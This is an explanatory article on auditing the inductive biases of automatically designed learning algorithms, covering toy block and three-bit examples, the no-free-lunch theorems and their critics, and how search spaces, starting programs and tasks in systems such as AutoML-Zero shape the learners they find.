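# Auditing the inductive biases of automatically designed learning algorithms

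## Machine-designed learning algorithms and their built-in assumptions

A learning algorithm, or learner, is a procedure that takes training data and returns a trained model. Until recently, people wrote nearly all learners by hand. Researchers now also find them by automated search, in which a program proposes candidate learners, tests them and keeps those that perform well. A machine-designed learner is one whose rule came wholly or partly from such a search. Like any learner, it makes assumptions about data it has not seen, but no designer chose or stated all of them. Auditing its inductive bias means trying to find those assumptions and test where they hold.

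### Learners, models and the two loops

The learner and the model are easy to confuse because both are software and both may be neural networks. In a spam filter, the model is the function that maps an email to a verdict, and the learner is the procedure that produced this function from labelled emails. The same learner, run on labelled photographs of skin lesions, would produce a quite different model. A bad assumption in the learner can therefore affect every model trained with it, while a fault in the spam filter's model affects only that filter.

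Most modern learners work by making repeated small corrections to a model's numerical parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to those parameters would raise the model's error fastest. The update rule turns gradients, or experience more generally, into parameter changes. In many machine-designed learners, a search produced only the update rule, and people supplied the rest.

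The inner loop is one run of the learner on one task. The outer loop, or the search, proposes, scores and changes learners over many such runs. It scores candidates on search tasks, which papers usually call meta-training tasks. Held-out tasks (meta-test tasks) are those on which no candidate learner ran during the search. They differ from held-out examples, which researchers commonly set aside within a single task to check the trained model, and which the outer loop may use to compute its score.

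This layered picture predates the current systems. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) described learning as search on several tiers. On the first tier, a learner searches through hypotheses about the data. On the second, a system searches through the biases that govern the first search. The third tier holds the "meta-biases" that govern the second search. This third tier matters to an auditor because the outer loop has its own biases. It can only find learners that its programming language or network design can express, and it tries some of them before others.

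### Inductive bias

The standard definition of bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In 1980 he used the term for anything, apart from "strict consistency with the instances" (the training examples), that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. Gordon and desJardins illustrate the idea with toy blocks. A learner has to work out from two examples which blocks are stable when placed on a table. A small blue cube is stable, and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that prefers colour and size to shape may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, while one that uses only shape will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not.

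| Small block | In the training data? | Colour learner | Shape learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | Yes, stable | Stable | Stable |
| Red sphere | Yes, unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Blue sphere | No | Stable | Unstable |
| Red cube | No | Unstable | Stable |

Both learners fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about every small block they have not seen. There are four ways to label the two unseen blocks, and all four are consistent with the two training examples, so each learner's bias determines its predictions. Here the shape learner happens to be right, because shape decides whether a block rolls. If the task had been to pick out the blocks with blue paint, the same bias would have made it wrong on both unseen blocks.

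Gordon and desJardins widen Mitchell's definition to cover any factor that influences the choice of hypothesis, including consistency with the data. Griffiths (2020) defines inductive bias in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* as anything other than the data that influences the conclusion. Mitchell's definition is the most useful for an audit because it suggests a test. An auditor can find several hypotheses that fit the training data equally well, run the learner, and see which one it returns. With noisy data, however, a good learner will often reject a hypothesis that fits perfectly in favour of a smoother one that fits a little worse. How much fit it gives up is also an assumption about the world, and Mitchell's definition leaves it out. The broader definitions cover this case directly, but an auditor using Mitchell's has to compare hypotheses that misfit by the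 same amount.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Some biases are visible in the learner's specification. If the designer leaves colour out of the inputs, the learner cannot learn the colour rule, however much it trains. The architecture of a neural network, meaning the way its units connect, also restricts or favours hypotheses. A prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, is more explicit still, and Griffiths recommends using priors to characterise learners' predispositions. In the blocks example, if the prior is 0.8 for the shape rule and 0.2 for the colour rule, those probabilities stay the same after both examples, because both rules predicted them with certainty.

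An implicit bias arises from the way training proceeds and is not stated anywhere in the specification. The usual sources are the optimiser (the update rule and its settings), the initialisation (the starting parameter values) and the stopping time.

A very small model can illustrate all three. Colour is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and shape is +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. The model multiplies colour by one weight and shape by another, then adds the results. A positive total means "stable". The training targets are +1 for the blue cube and −1 for the red sphere. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit these targets exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions, including pure colour (1, 0) and pure shape (0, 1). Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving the weights slightly against the gradient of the squared error. Colour and shape have equal values in both training examples,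 so the gradient is always the same for both weights.

| Starting weights (colour, shape) | Step sizes | Final weights | Output for the small blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Equal | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, undecided |
| (0.6, 0) | Equal | (0.8, 0.2) | +0.6, stable |
| (0, 0.6) | Equal | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6, unstable |
| (0, 0) | Colour three times shape | (0.75, 0.25) | +0.5, stable |

The model, the data and the final training error are the same in every row. Only the starting point or the step sizes differ, and these determine what the model predicts for the unseen block. Stopping time can matter just as much. If training starts at (0, 0.2) with the colour step three times as large, the weights pass through (0.15, 0.25) on their way to (0.6, 0.4). At the earlier point, the model already classifies both training blocks correctly and predicts that the blue sphere is unstable. By the end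 of training, it predicts that the blue sphere is stable.

Gordon and desJardins use a different pair of terms that overlaps with this one. A representational bias defines which hypotheses the learner can express, and a procedural bias determines the order in which it tries them. Architecture is mostly representational, and the effects in the table are procedural. The two pairs don't match exactly, because a written instruction to try short hypotheses first is both procedural and explicit. For an audit, it matters more whether somebody can read the bias in the specification or has to derive it or run the learner to find it.

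### Three forms of machine-designed learner

A machine-designed learner may be a short evolved program. The search starts from simple programs, changes them at random and keeps the variants that score well. This kind of search produced Lion, an optimiser that consists of a few lines of arithmetic, and AutoML-Zero used one to assemble whole learners from elementary mathematical operations. The auditor can read every line, work out by algebra what it does to the parameters, and delete lines to see what changes. If the researchers kept a log, the auditor can also inspect the program's ancestors. However, evolved code comes without explanation, and a line may be essential or may do nothing and have survived because it did no harm.

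In the second form, a neural network computes the updates. When such a network serves as an optimiser, it is called a learned optimiser, and its trained weights determine how another model's parameters change. DiscoRL, the rule that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), replaces hand-written equations with a network of this general kind. An auditor who has the weights has the complete rule, but can't read them like a formula. In practice, the auditor can feed the network chosen gradients, rewards or predictions, record the updates it produces, and look for a simpler description that matches them.

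A language model under evolutionary selection can also write the learner as ordinary code. The model proposes edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and high-scoring versions become the starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has produced algorithms for solving games in this way. This code is the easiest of the three to read, since it usually has sensible variable names and comments, and the auditor may also have the prompts and earlier versions. However, the model generates the comments alongside the code, while a line survives because the program containing it scored well, so a comment such as "for stability" may have nothing to do with why the line was kept. The model has also learned from a great deal of published work on learning algorithms, so some assumptions in its code may come from that work without anyone having decided that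 they suit the new problem.

### Why an audit is needed

A person who designs a learning algorithm by hand can explain the choices behind it, whereas an automated search supplies only a score. For example, a designer who makes the algorithm use shape might explain that round things roll. That reason is useful beyond the original examples because it also indicates where the bias will fail, such as on a sphere with a flattened base, which will not roll.

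The blocks example shows that a score may not reveal which bias a learner has. Suppose a search compares the colour learner with the shape learner on a hundred search tasks, and in all of them every cube is blue and every sphere is red. Both learners score 100%, and the search keeps one of them, perhaps because it came up first or because its program was shorter. Either learner would also score 100% on held-out tasks drawn from the same box of toys, so a strong held-out result is compatible with both biases. A single red cube would distinguish the two learners. Unless someone includes one, the choice between two very different assumptions will be accidental and will go unnoticed.

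People also adopt plenty of methods because they did well on a benchmark and explain them afterwards, sometimes wrongly, so the contrast between human and automated design is one of degree. Even so, when a designer states a reason, others can check it and refute it if it is wrong. Gordon and desJardins made a related complaint about human engineers who embed implicit biases in their search heuristics. When debugging a faulty heuristic, these engineers cannot cleanly separate the bias from the hypotheses. This is the normal situation with machine-designed learners, and there is no engineer who remembers what the heuristic was for. Automated search does have one advantage over a human designer, since an auditor with the code and enough computing power can rerun it on different tasks and see whether it produces a different learner.

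Machine design has also moved beyond toy problems. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed many existing reinforcement-learning algorithms on a variety of benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as increasingly involved in building their own successors. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the company's self-reported figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude models "lead", meaning they complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. The figure does not show how much of that work is the design of learning rules. Outside checks are still limited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR,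 a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative.

An audit starts by asking what the search favoured, given the learners it could express, the tasks it scored them on, and what the score rewarded. The answers suggest possible biases. For example, a search on tasks with uniformly coloured cubes may have left colour and shape entangled. The auditor then establishes how the rule changes parameters and which of its components matter. Knowing the rule is not enough to know its bias, since the same gradient descent gave opposite answers from different starting points in the small linear model. The auditor therefore has to ask which functions the complete learner prefers among those that fit the data. The last step is to test how far the findings extend to larger models, longer training, and tasks unlike any that the search or the auditor has tried.

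## What the no-free-lunch theorems allow an audit to claim

Nobody could have said whether the colour learner or the shape learner was better without knowing what makes a block stable. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point. They show that if every possible target (the true function from inputs to labels) counts equally, all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs. Some researchers have concluded that a general-purpose learner cannot exist, and others that the theorems have no practical relevance. The dispute matters to an auditor because it is about how much anyone can conclude about a learner without assuming something about its tasks.

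### The supervised-learning theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their off-training-set error, the proportion of mistakes on inputs absent from the training data. He showed that for any two learners A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error as targets on which B does. With two possible labels, every learner's error averages exactly 50% over all targets.

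The result depends on four assumptions. Only unseen inputs count towards the error. The average gives every target the same weight. The error measure is zero-one loss, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. The labels of the unseen inputs do not affect which training data the learner receives.

Learners can differ on average when these conditions don't hold. Most of learning theory counts mistakes on all inputs, including those in the training data, and by that measure a learner gains by memorising its examples. The loss function can also create differences. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every input, while one that answers only 0 or 1 averages 0.5 over all targets. Wolpert noted in a 1995 preprint that quadratic loss allows such differences even with no assumption about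 the target. The last condition fails if somebody removes examples from a data set because of their labels, since an input's absence is then a clue to its label.

The proof starts with fixed training data and one unseen input, x. The targets that agree with the training data can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their label for x. The learner receives the same data from both, so it makes the same prediction for x, which is right for one target and wrong for the other. Its average error on x is therefore 1/2. The same holds for every unseen input and every possible set of training labels, so the overall average is also 1/2. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for K labels, where the average error is (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten labels. The argument holds however the learner works, whether it is gradient descent,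 an evolved program or a rule that ignores its data.

### A three-bit example

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight possible bowls, which can be written as three-bit inputs. Suppose the training data contain 000, 001, 010 and 011, all labeled 0, and 100, labeled 1. The three remaining inputs, 101, 110 and 111, can be labeled in 2³ = 8 ways. One learner selects a single bit that matches the training labels, here the first, and predicts 1 for all three. Another learner always predicts the most common training label, which is 0.

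| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Mistakes of the single-bit learner (predicts 1, 1, 1) | Mistakes of the majority learner (predicts 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Any other set of three predictions would also make 12 mistakes in total across the eight combinations, because one combination always gives no mistakes, three give one, three give two, and one gives three.

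Now suppose we know that the label always equals one of the bits or its negation. That leaves six possible targets instead of 256. Any two of the six agree on at most four inputs, so five labels are always enough to identify the right one, and the single-bit learner makes no mistakes. The majority learner does much worse than random guessing. Each of the six targets has four 0s and four 1s, so the more common label in the training data is the less common one among the remaining inputs. With these five training inputs, the majority learner gets 78% of its predictions wrong on average across the six targets.

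The theorem still holds over all 256 targets. A learner that makes no mistakes on the six must average 51.2% error on the other 250. This loss is small because it is spread over so many targets, and it doesn't matter if those targets never occur. Kernel regression follows a similar conservation law, in which a learner that does better on some functions does worse on others.

### The separate theorem on search

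In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a different theorem. An optimisation algorithm looks for an input with a low or high value by trying inputs one at a time and observing the value of each. Averaged over all possible functions from inputs to values, every algorithm has the same probability of observing any given sequence of values, provided that repeat visits to an input do not count. Suppose there are three inputs and each has a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. Any search finds a 1 on its first try in four of them and within two tries in six, whatever order it follows. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that moves towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that moves towards lower values.

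Both theorems apply to machine-designed learners, but at different points. The 1997 theorem applies to the outer loop, which searches for a high-scoring learner. Without some assumption about how scores vary from one program to another, evolution has no advantage over trying programs at random. Whether a learner with an excellent score will also do well on other tasks is a question about unseen cases, which the 1996 theorem covers and the 1997 theorem does not.

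Wolpert and Macready also give a formula that is useful for an audit. The probability that an algorithm achieves a given result is the sum, over all possible problems, of the probability of the problem multiplied by the probability that the algorithm achieves the result on it. An auditor can learn a great deal about the second probability by examining the algorithm, because for a given problem it depends only on the algorithm. But no examination of the algorithm can reveal the first probability, which depends only on the world.

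### Choosing a learner by its past scores

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the supervised-learning theorem to the choice between algorithms. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each produce a search algorithm for any problem they receive. Each problem is an input, labeled 1 if Smith's algorithm does better. One observer predicts that whoever won most of the past problems will keep winning, and another predicts that the loser will start to win. Averaged over all possible patterns of wins, the two observers predict equally well, even if Jones's algorithms search at random.

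The example describes how an outer loop chooses a learner if we replace the professors with two candidate learners and the problems with tasks. If there are eight possible tasks and candidate A beats candidate B on the five tried so far, there are still eight possible combinations of winners on the other three. Testing on held-out tasks usefully adds to the known results, but the next task is always untried. To expect A to win again, the designer must assume that later tasks resemble the earlier ones in whatever respect made A win. Statistical bounds for new tasks from the same source start from an assumption of this kind.

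Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners on a single data set. It holds out part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-out part. Anti-cross-validation picks the candidate that makes the most. Each procedure, together with its list of candidates, turns training data into predictions, so it is itself a learner, and the theorem implies that both average 50% accuracy.

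The three-bit inputs show that anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation even when the target is simple. The candidates are the majority learner and a minority learner, which always predicts the rarer label, and the training data are the five labeled examples in the table. When each example is hidden in turn, the majority learner makes one mistake, on 100, and the minority learner makes four. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority learner, and anti-cross-validation picks the minority learner. If the true label is the first bit, the majority learner gets all three unseen inputs wrong and the minority learner gets them all right. The training data include every input that begins with 0 but only one that begins with 1, so success on the hidden examples is a poor guide to the remaining inputs. A search whose tasks all come from one part of a field can go wrong in the same way.

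Such cases are easy to build with eight inputs. Wolpert accepts that they are difficult to produce in general, and that hardly any scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation. He regards testing on hidden data as a formal version of the scientific method. He thinks it relies on an implicit prior that nobody disputes but nobody has managed to write down. An auditor who reports a good score on held-out tasks relies on the same prior. That seems reasonable, but the auditor should still ask what the prior assumes about the tasks in question.

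### The dispute over the uniform average

Critics object that the uniform average describes a world unlike ours. If every sequence of 0s and 1s were equally likely, the next item after a million 1s in a row would still be as likely to be 0 as 1. All learners would therefore be equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who say the uniform distribution defines a universe "in which learning is impossible".

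Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the world follows it. He adds that a non-uniform world does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithms also perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. Wolpert and Macready likewise say that structure must be "known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm" before it can support that choice. In the three-bit example, suppose the world contains only the six single-bit targets. The single-bit learner then gets all three inputs outside the training set right. It gets all three wrong if each of the six targets instead follows a single bit on the five training inputs and its negation on the other three. Both worlds are far from uniform, so knowing only that the world has structure doesn't tell us which of them we are in.

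Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average over distributions is itself a uniform average, so they think Wolpert still has to justify weighting the distributions equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the chance that the universe produces one learning situation rather than another.

They also propose a weaker statement that needs no weights. For any learner that depends on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This is easy to prove in the three-bit case, because some target has the opposite label to the learner's prediction on each of the three unseen inputs. The learner gets all three wrong on that target, while a learner that always returns the target gets them right.

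All an auditor needs from the no-free-lunch theorems is that every learner, including one with a perfect record, does badly in some situations. This result leaves open how common those situations are, and they may be very rare. But because they exist, a claim such as "this learner generalises well" is incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

### Weighting targets by simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform weights with weights that favour simple targets. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million 1s, while a record of a million coin tosses needs a program about a million bits long. They adopt the Solomonoff prior, which counts every program that produces the string and halves a program's contribution for each extra bit of length.

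With these weights and enough inputs, some learner averages below 50% error. The proof uses a learner that answers 1 whenever all its training labels are 1. As the number of inputs grows, the target that is 1 everywhere keeps at least a fixed share of the weight, while the combined weight of the targets that are 1 on all the training inputs but 0 on some others shrinks towards zero. The learner therefore gains more on the first target than it loses on the others. On the remaining targets, it can keep its average error at or below 50% by choosing the better of "always 0" and "always 1". Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since the gain may be tiny.

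Their other, much stronger result bounds the error of a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training labels. When the set of inputs is large and easy to describe, and only a small fraction θ of them have labels, the error is at most about 2C/(nθ), where C is the complexity of the target in bits and n is the number of inputs. For a 1,000-bit target and a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, the bound is about 2%.

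The training inputs also have to be well spread. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings, the label is the first bit, and the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0. The simplest consistent function is then likely to be "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training inputs at random would very probably prevent this. No computer can run the learner exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, but ordinary compression programs can approximate it.

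Wolpert replies that this work assumes a particular prior and then finds that some learners suit it better than others, which the theorems have always allowed. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is a bias, but they argue that it is a universal one because it favours no style of structured problem over another.

That claim is questionable because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. Changing the language alters the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. Lattimore and Hutter estimate the constants in their theorem at roughly 100 to 500, which matters little with a million inputs but a great deal with eight. In a language whose basic operation reads one bit, the shortest rule that fits the five labels in the table is "the first bit", and the rule "only 100" needs three tests. In a language whose basic operation compares the whole input with a stored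 example, "only 100" needs one test and the first-bit rule needs four. A learner that picks the shortest rule predicts 1, 1, 1 for the other three inputs in the first language and 0, 0, 0 in the second. If a search favours short programs, an auditor should ask which operations are short to write in its language.

### Low complexity in real data and neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data have low complexity, that neural networks are biased toward low complexity too, and that this match explains why similar networks succeed at so many tasks. Low complexity is rare among all possible data, since at most one binary string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

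To measure the complexity of real labels, they trained networks and used the predictions to compress the labels. The compressed size includes the bits that describe the network and the bits that correct its predictions, so good predictions make it smaller. Simple fully connected networks compressed the labels of most of the tabular data sets they tried. Convolutional networks, which suit images because they look for local patterns, compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

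They then trained small convolutional networks on tables, such as records of advertising clicks or airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks did well even though the data had no spatial layout. A bound on their error, calculated from the training error and the compressed size of the trained network, was close to their actual error on test data.

Another experiment tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences generated from expressions that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The researchers measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it. On sequences of 30 numerical tokens, the probability that GPT-3 assigned fell exponentially as complexity rose. The 175-billion-parameter version gave simple sequences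 more probability than a much smaller version did.

GPT-3 could have acquired its preference for simple sequences from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights have it too. The researchers had each untrained model produce one binary sequence of length 10, and sequences that repeat a short pattern came out exponentially more often than complex ones. They also collected 100,000 sequences of length 100 from untrained models, trained models and a uniform random source. On average, both kinds of model produced simpler sequences than the random source.

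For an audit, the result on untrained networks is probably the most informative, because the preference exists before any update rule is applied. Goldblum and colleagues go further and attribute good generalisation largely to the design of the architecture, with the optimiser adding at most a small gain. If they are right, a search that changes only the update rule may leave most of the learner's bias as its human designers made it. Their claim can't hold for every learner, because in the linear model of the blocks, the step sizes alone determined the prediction for the blue sphere.

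A preference for low complexity is also a coarse description of a bias. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" are equally short, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour either. The experiments measured complexity differently, by the length of an arithmetic expression for GPT-3 and the length of a repeating pattern for GPT-2, and the objection about description languages applies to both measures. The evidence from real data may be skewed, since people tend to publish data sets on which some method has already learned something. Networks also don't favour every simple function. Goldblum and colleagues cite findings that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure.

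They also reject the idea that somebody must choose a learner by hand for each problem. Suppose a practitioner compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best. They calculate that, with probability above 99%, its error on fresh examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. (The formula they print gives a tighter 2.4.) The number of models enters the bound only through its logarithm, so an outer loop can try a very large number of candidates without much overfitting, but only if the fresh examples come from the same source as the validation examples. The professors example shows what happens without that assumption.

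Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias. They are right that the theorems are no argument against automated design or broadly useful learners. But their own explanation depends on both a property of the tasks and a matching preference in the learner.

### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard learners are justified despite the theorems. They distinguish data-only learners, whose only input is data, from model-dependent learners, which also need the user to state an assumption. They use "model" to mean a class of hypotheses, sometimes with prior probabilities. The term "hypothesis class" avoids confusion with the trained model that a learner returns.

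Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, takes a hypothesis class and returns the member with the fewest training mistakes. If the class is the six single-bit functions and the target is one of them, any five correct labels are enough for it to return the target. A procedure that returned the member with the most training mistakes would choose the negation of the target and be wrong on every unseen input. Minimising training mistakes is therefore provably better than maximising them when the target is in this class.

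Bayesian learning has a similar justification, whose strength depends on where the prior came from. If the prior expresses the user's real beliefs, the user must believe that the resulting predictions are the best available. Many practitioners choose a prior partly for convenience, and their guarantee is weaker. If the prior is suitable, the hypothesis class contains the truth, and some mild conditions hold, the learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error as data accumulate.

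Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's point about David Hume's argument against induction. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A claim about one learner and one kind of task can rest on a local assumption, for which there may be separate evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this evidence will need assumptions of its own, so the regress does not end. In practice, an auditor can stop at an assumption that the learner's users can check or are willing to accept.

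Machine-designed learners often have no place for the user to state an assumption. An evolved program may combine the procedure and its bias in the same few lines, so the auditor has to work out which hypothesis class, or which ranking of hypotheses, would explain its behaviour. If people supply part of the learner, such as the architecture for a learned optimiser, any claim the audit makes has to name that part too.

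Wolpert has a separate reservation about learning theory's guarantees, many of which fix the target, average over the training sets it could have produced, and count mistakes on all inputs. But a user has one training set and wants to know the error on unseen inputs. Wolpert argues that deriving this error from such a guarantee requires a prior over targets, even when the training set is a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An auditor who quotes a guarantee should therefore state which error it concerns.

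### The form of a defensible claim

A defensible claim about how a learner will generalise has the form "if tasks have property P, this learner generalises in manner Q". For the single-bit learner, the claim would be that if the label always equals one of the three bits or its negation, and the training data correctly label any five of the eight inputs, the learner labels the other three inputs correctly. Here P covers the target and the amount and quality of the data. For a larger learner, P would also cover the architecture, the initialisation and the length of training.

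P has to be checkable without running the learner. "Tasks on which it does well" would make the claim true of any learner. "Tasks with structure" is not much better, because some kinds of structure make the single-bit learner always right and others always wrong. Q has to be specific enough to turn out false, such as an error rate or a choice between two named rules. "It prefers simple functions" is too vague until someone specifies the description language.

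The auditor can prove that Q follows from P, or test the claim on artificial tasks built to have P. A single task with P on which the learner does not behave as Q describes refutes the claim. Whether a user's own tasks have P is a separate question that requires evidence about where those tasks come from. A benchmark score does not distinguish between the two questions, because a low score may mean either that the learner lacks the bias the auditor ascribed to it or that the benchmark tasks lack P.

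The claim should also include whatever the auditor knows about how the learner behaves when P is false. Suppose the true label is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1. No single bit fits all five training inputs, so a learner that chooses the closest match picks the second bit, with one training mistake. It then gets all three unseen inputs wrong, but the user can at least tell from the training mistake that the claim does not apply. Now suppose the true label is 1 only for the input 100. The first bit fits all five training labels, so the learner picks it and again gets all three unseen inputs wrong. This time the user cannot tell from the training data that P is false.

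## Reading assumptions from the record of the search

To claim that "if tasks have property P, this learner generalises in manner Q", an auditor needs a candidate for P. The auditor can find several before running the learner by reading how its developers set up the search, because the selected learner may depend on anything they held fixed or rewarded. The evidence is usually in the paper's appendices, the code and configuration files, the log of candidate learners and their scores, and, if a language model wrote the candidates, its prompts.

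### How AutoML-Zero searches

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole learning algorithms with as little human design as possible. They published their code and a long supplement, so their search is easier to audit than most.

Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills a small memory with starting values. Predict receives an example's features and writes a prediction to a fixed place in the memory. Learn also receives the correct label and can change the stored values. To evaluate a program on a task, the system runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs only Predict on validation examples. The program's score is its median accuracy over several tasks.

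In the main experiment, 10,000 parallel processes each kept a population of 100 programs. In every cycle, a process drew ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made one random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The change could insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole function at random, or alter one argument of an instruction. The processes also exchanged programs.

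Half the processes worked on CIFAR-10 photographs and half on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and trucks. For each task, the researchers multiplied every image by the same random matrix, which reduced a photograph's 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and gave the programs only the result. On full-size photographs, the best evolved program later classified 84.1% of the test images correctly, against 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer neural network and 77.7% for a linear method.

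### The search space

The search space is the set of programs the search can write. AutoML-Zero offers 65 operations, which Real and colleagues chose because people typically learn them by the end of high school. They include no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning components. But programs handle one example at a time and have no loops, so they cannot express convolution or use techniques that average over a batch of examples. The winning program's lack of convolution is therefore not evidence that convolution was unhelpful.

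The search is also twice as likely to delete from a program as to insert into it, which pushes the population towards programs that these 65 operations can express briefly.

The limits on the search can change between experiments in the same paper. Real and colleagues report that evolution "invents" backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients layer by layer. In that experiment, programs could use only the 14 of 65 operations that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs, and each function had the same length as in a known solution. The experiment shows that evolution can assemble the method from its parts, but not that it would select the method over others. The supplement gives these limits, including the permitted operations for each experiment.

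Some developers exclude mechanisms on purpose. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had language models write update rules for reinforcement learning but banned several standard mechanisms, including bootstrapping, in which an agent trains its prediction of future reward on its own later predictions. A rule that cannot bootstrap has to learn from rewards the agent has received, so an auditor might suspect that it works only when they arrive fairly soon. But the ban covers only explicit use, and a program could compute something equivalent under another name, so the auditor still has to read the code.

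*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search space with a typed language for optimisers. Each program combines modules that set, for example, the direction and the scale of an update. A compiler checks what kind of object each operation receives and rejects a program that applies a matrix operation to a vector. The language can express close variants of several human-designed optimisers, so it builds in much of what experts already believed about optimisers.

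OPTScientist's winning optimiser, RS-MR, updates only a transformer's two-dimensional weight matrices. AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser, updates everything else, including the word embeddings, so anyone making a claim about RS-MR has to mention AdamW too. OPTScientist can also add operators to the language it writes optimisers in when repeated failures suggest that something is missing, so an auditor needs the version of the language from the round that produced RS-MR.

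### The starting program

In AutoML-Zero's main experiment, every program started empty. For a later set of experiments, the researchers saved time by starting from a working two-layer network that evolution had found with only 14 operations available. The later experiments allowed all 65, so an auditor who read only their list of operations would miss the earlier restriction that shaped the starting point.

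Comparing the starting program with the winning program line by line shows what the winner inherited. The search may have kept an inherited line after testing many alternatives, or it may never have tried a serious one. If the developers kept the log of candidates, an auditor can use it to tell which happened.

Starting points also matter when a language model does the searching. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) examines five problems, including circle packing and job scheduling, in which a model repeatedly revises earlier solutions. The quality of the early solutions predicted the final result, and solutions tended to become more alike during the search. Using part of the budget for independent first attempts, then starting the search from the best of them, improved the results of established systems by 2–21%.

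None of the five problems was to design a learning algorithm. If the pattern carries over, a winning learner will probably share many assumptions with the first good programs in the log, so an auditor should read those programs closely.

### The search tasks

The number of search tasks can determine whether the winning program learns anything. In one AutoML-Zero experiment, a small neural network with random weights generated the labels for each task. When the search used a single task, evolution produced a program with that network's prediction function and weights hard-coded. When the search used many tasks (up to 100), each with different weights, hard-coding no longer worked, and evolution produced code that learns the weights from data.

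Real and colleagues also changed the tasks' properties. They ran 30 searches on each kind of altered task and 30 control searches, all starting from the two-layer network.

| Search tasks | Control tasks | What evolution produced | Searches | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 examples, 100 passes | 800 examples, 100 passes | Random noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 800 examples, 10 passes | 800 examples, 100 passes | Step sizes that shrink during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
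| Ten classes | Two classes | Step sizes computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Each mechanism appeared mainly in response to one kind of task. A network can easily memorise just 80 examples, and noise makes this harder. Noise also builds in the assumption that small disturbances should not change the label. The paper gives p < 0.0005 for this difference. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.005, which is weaker evidence, but the difference is still hard to attribute to luck.

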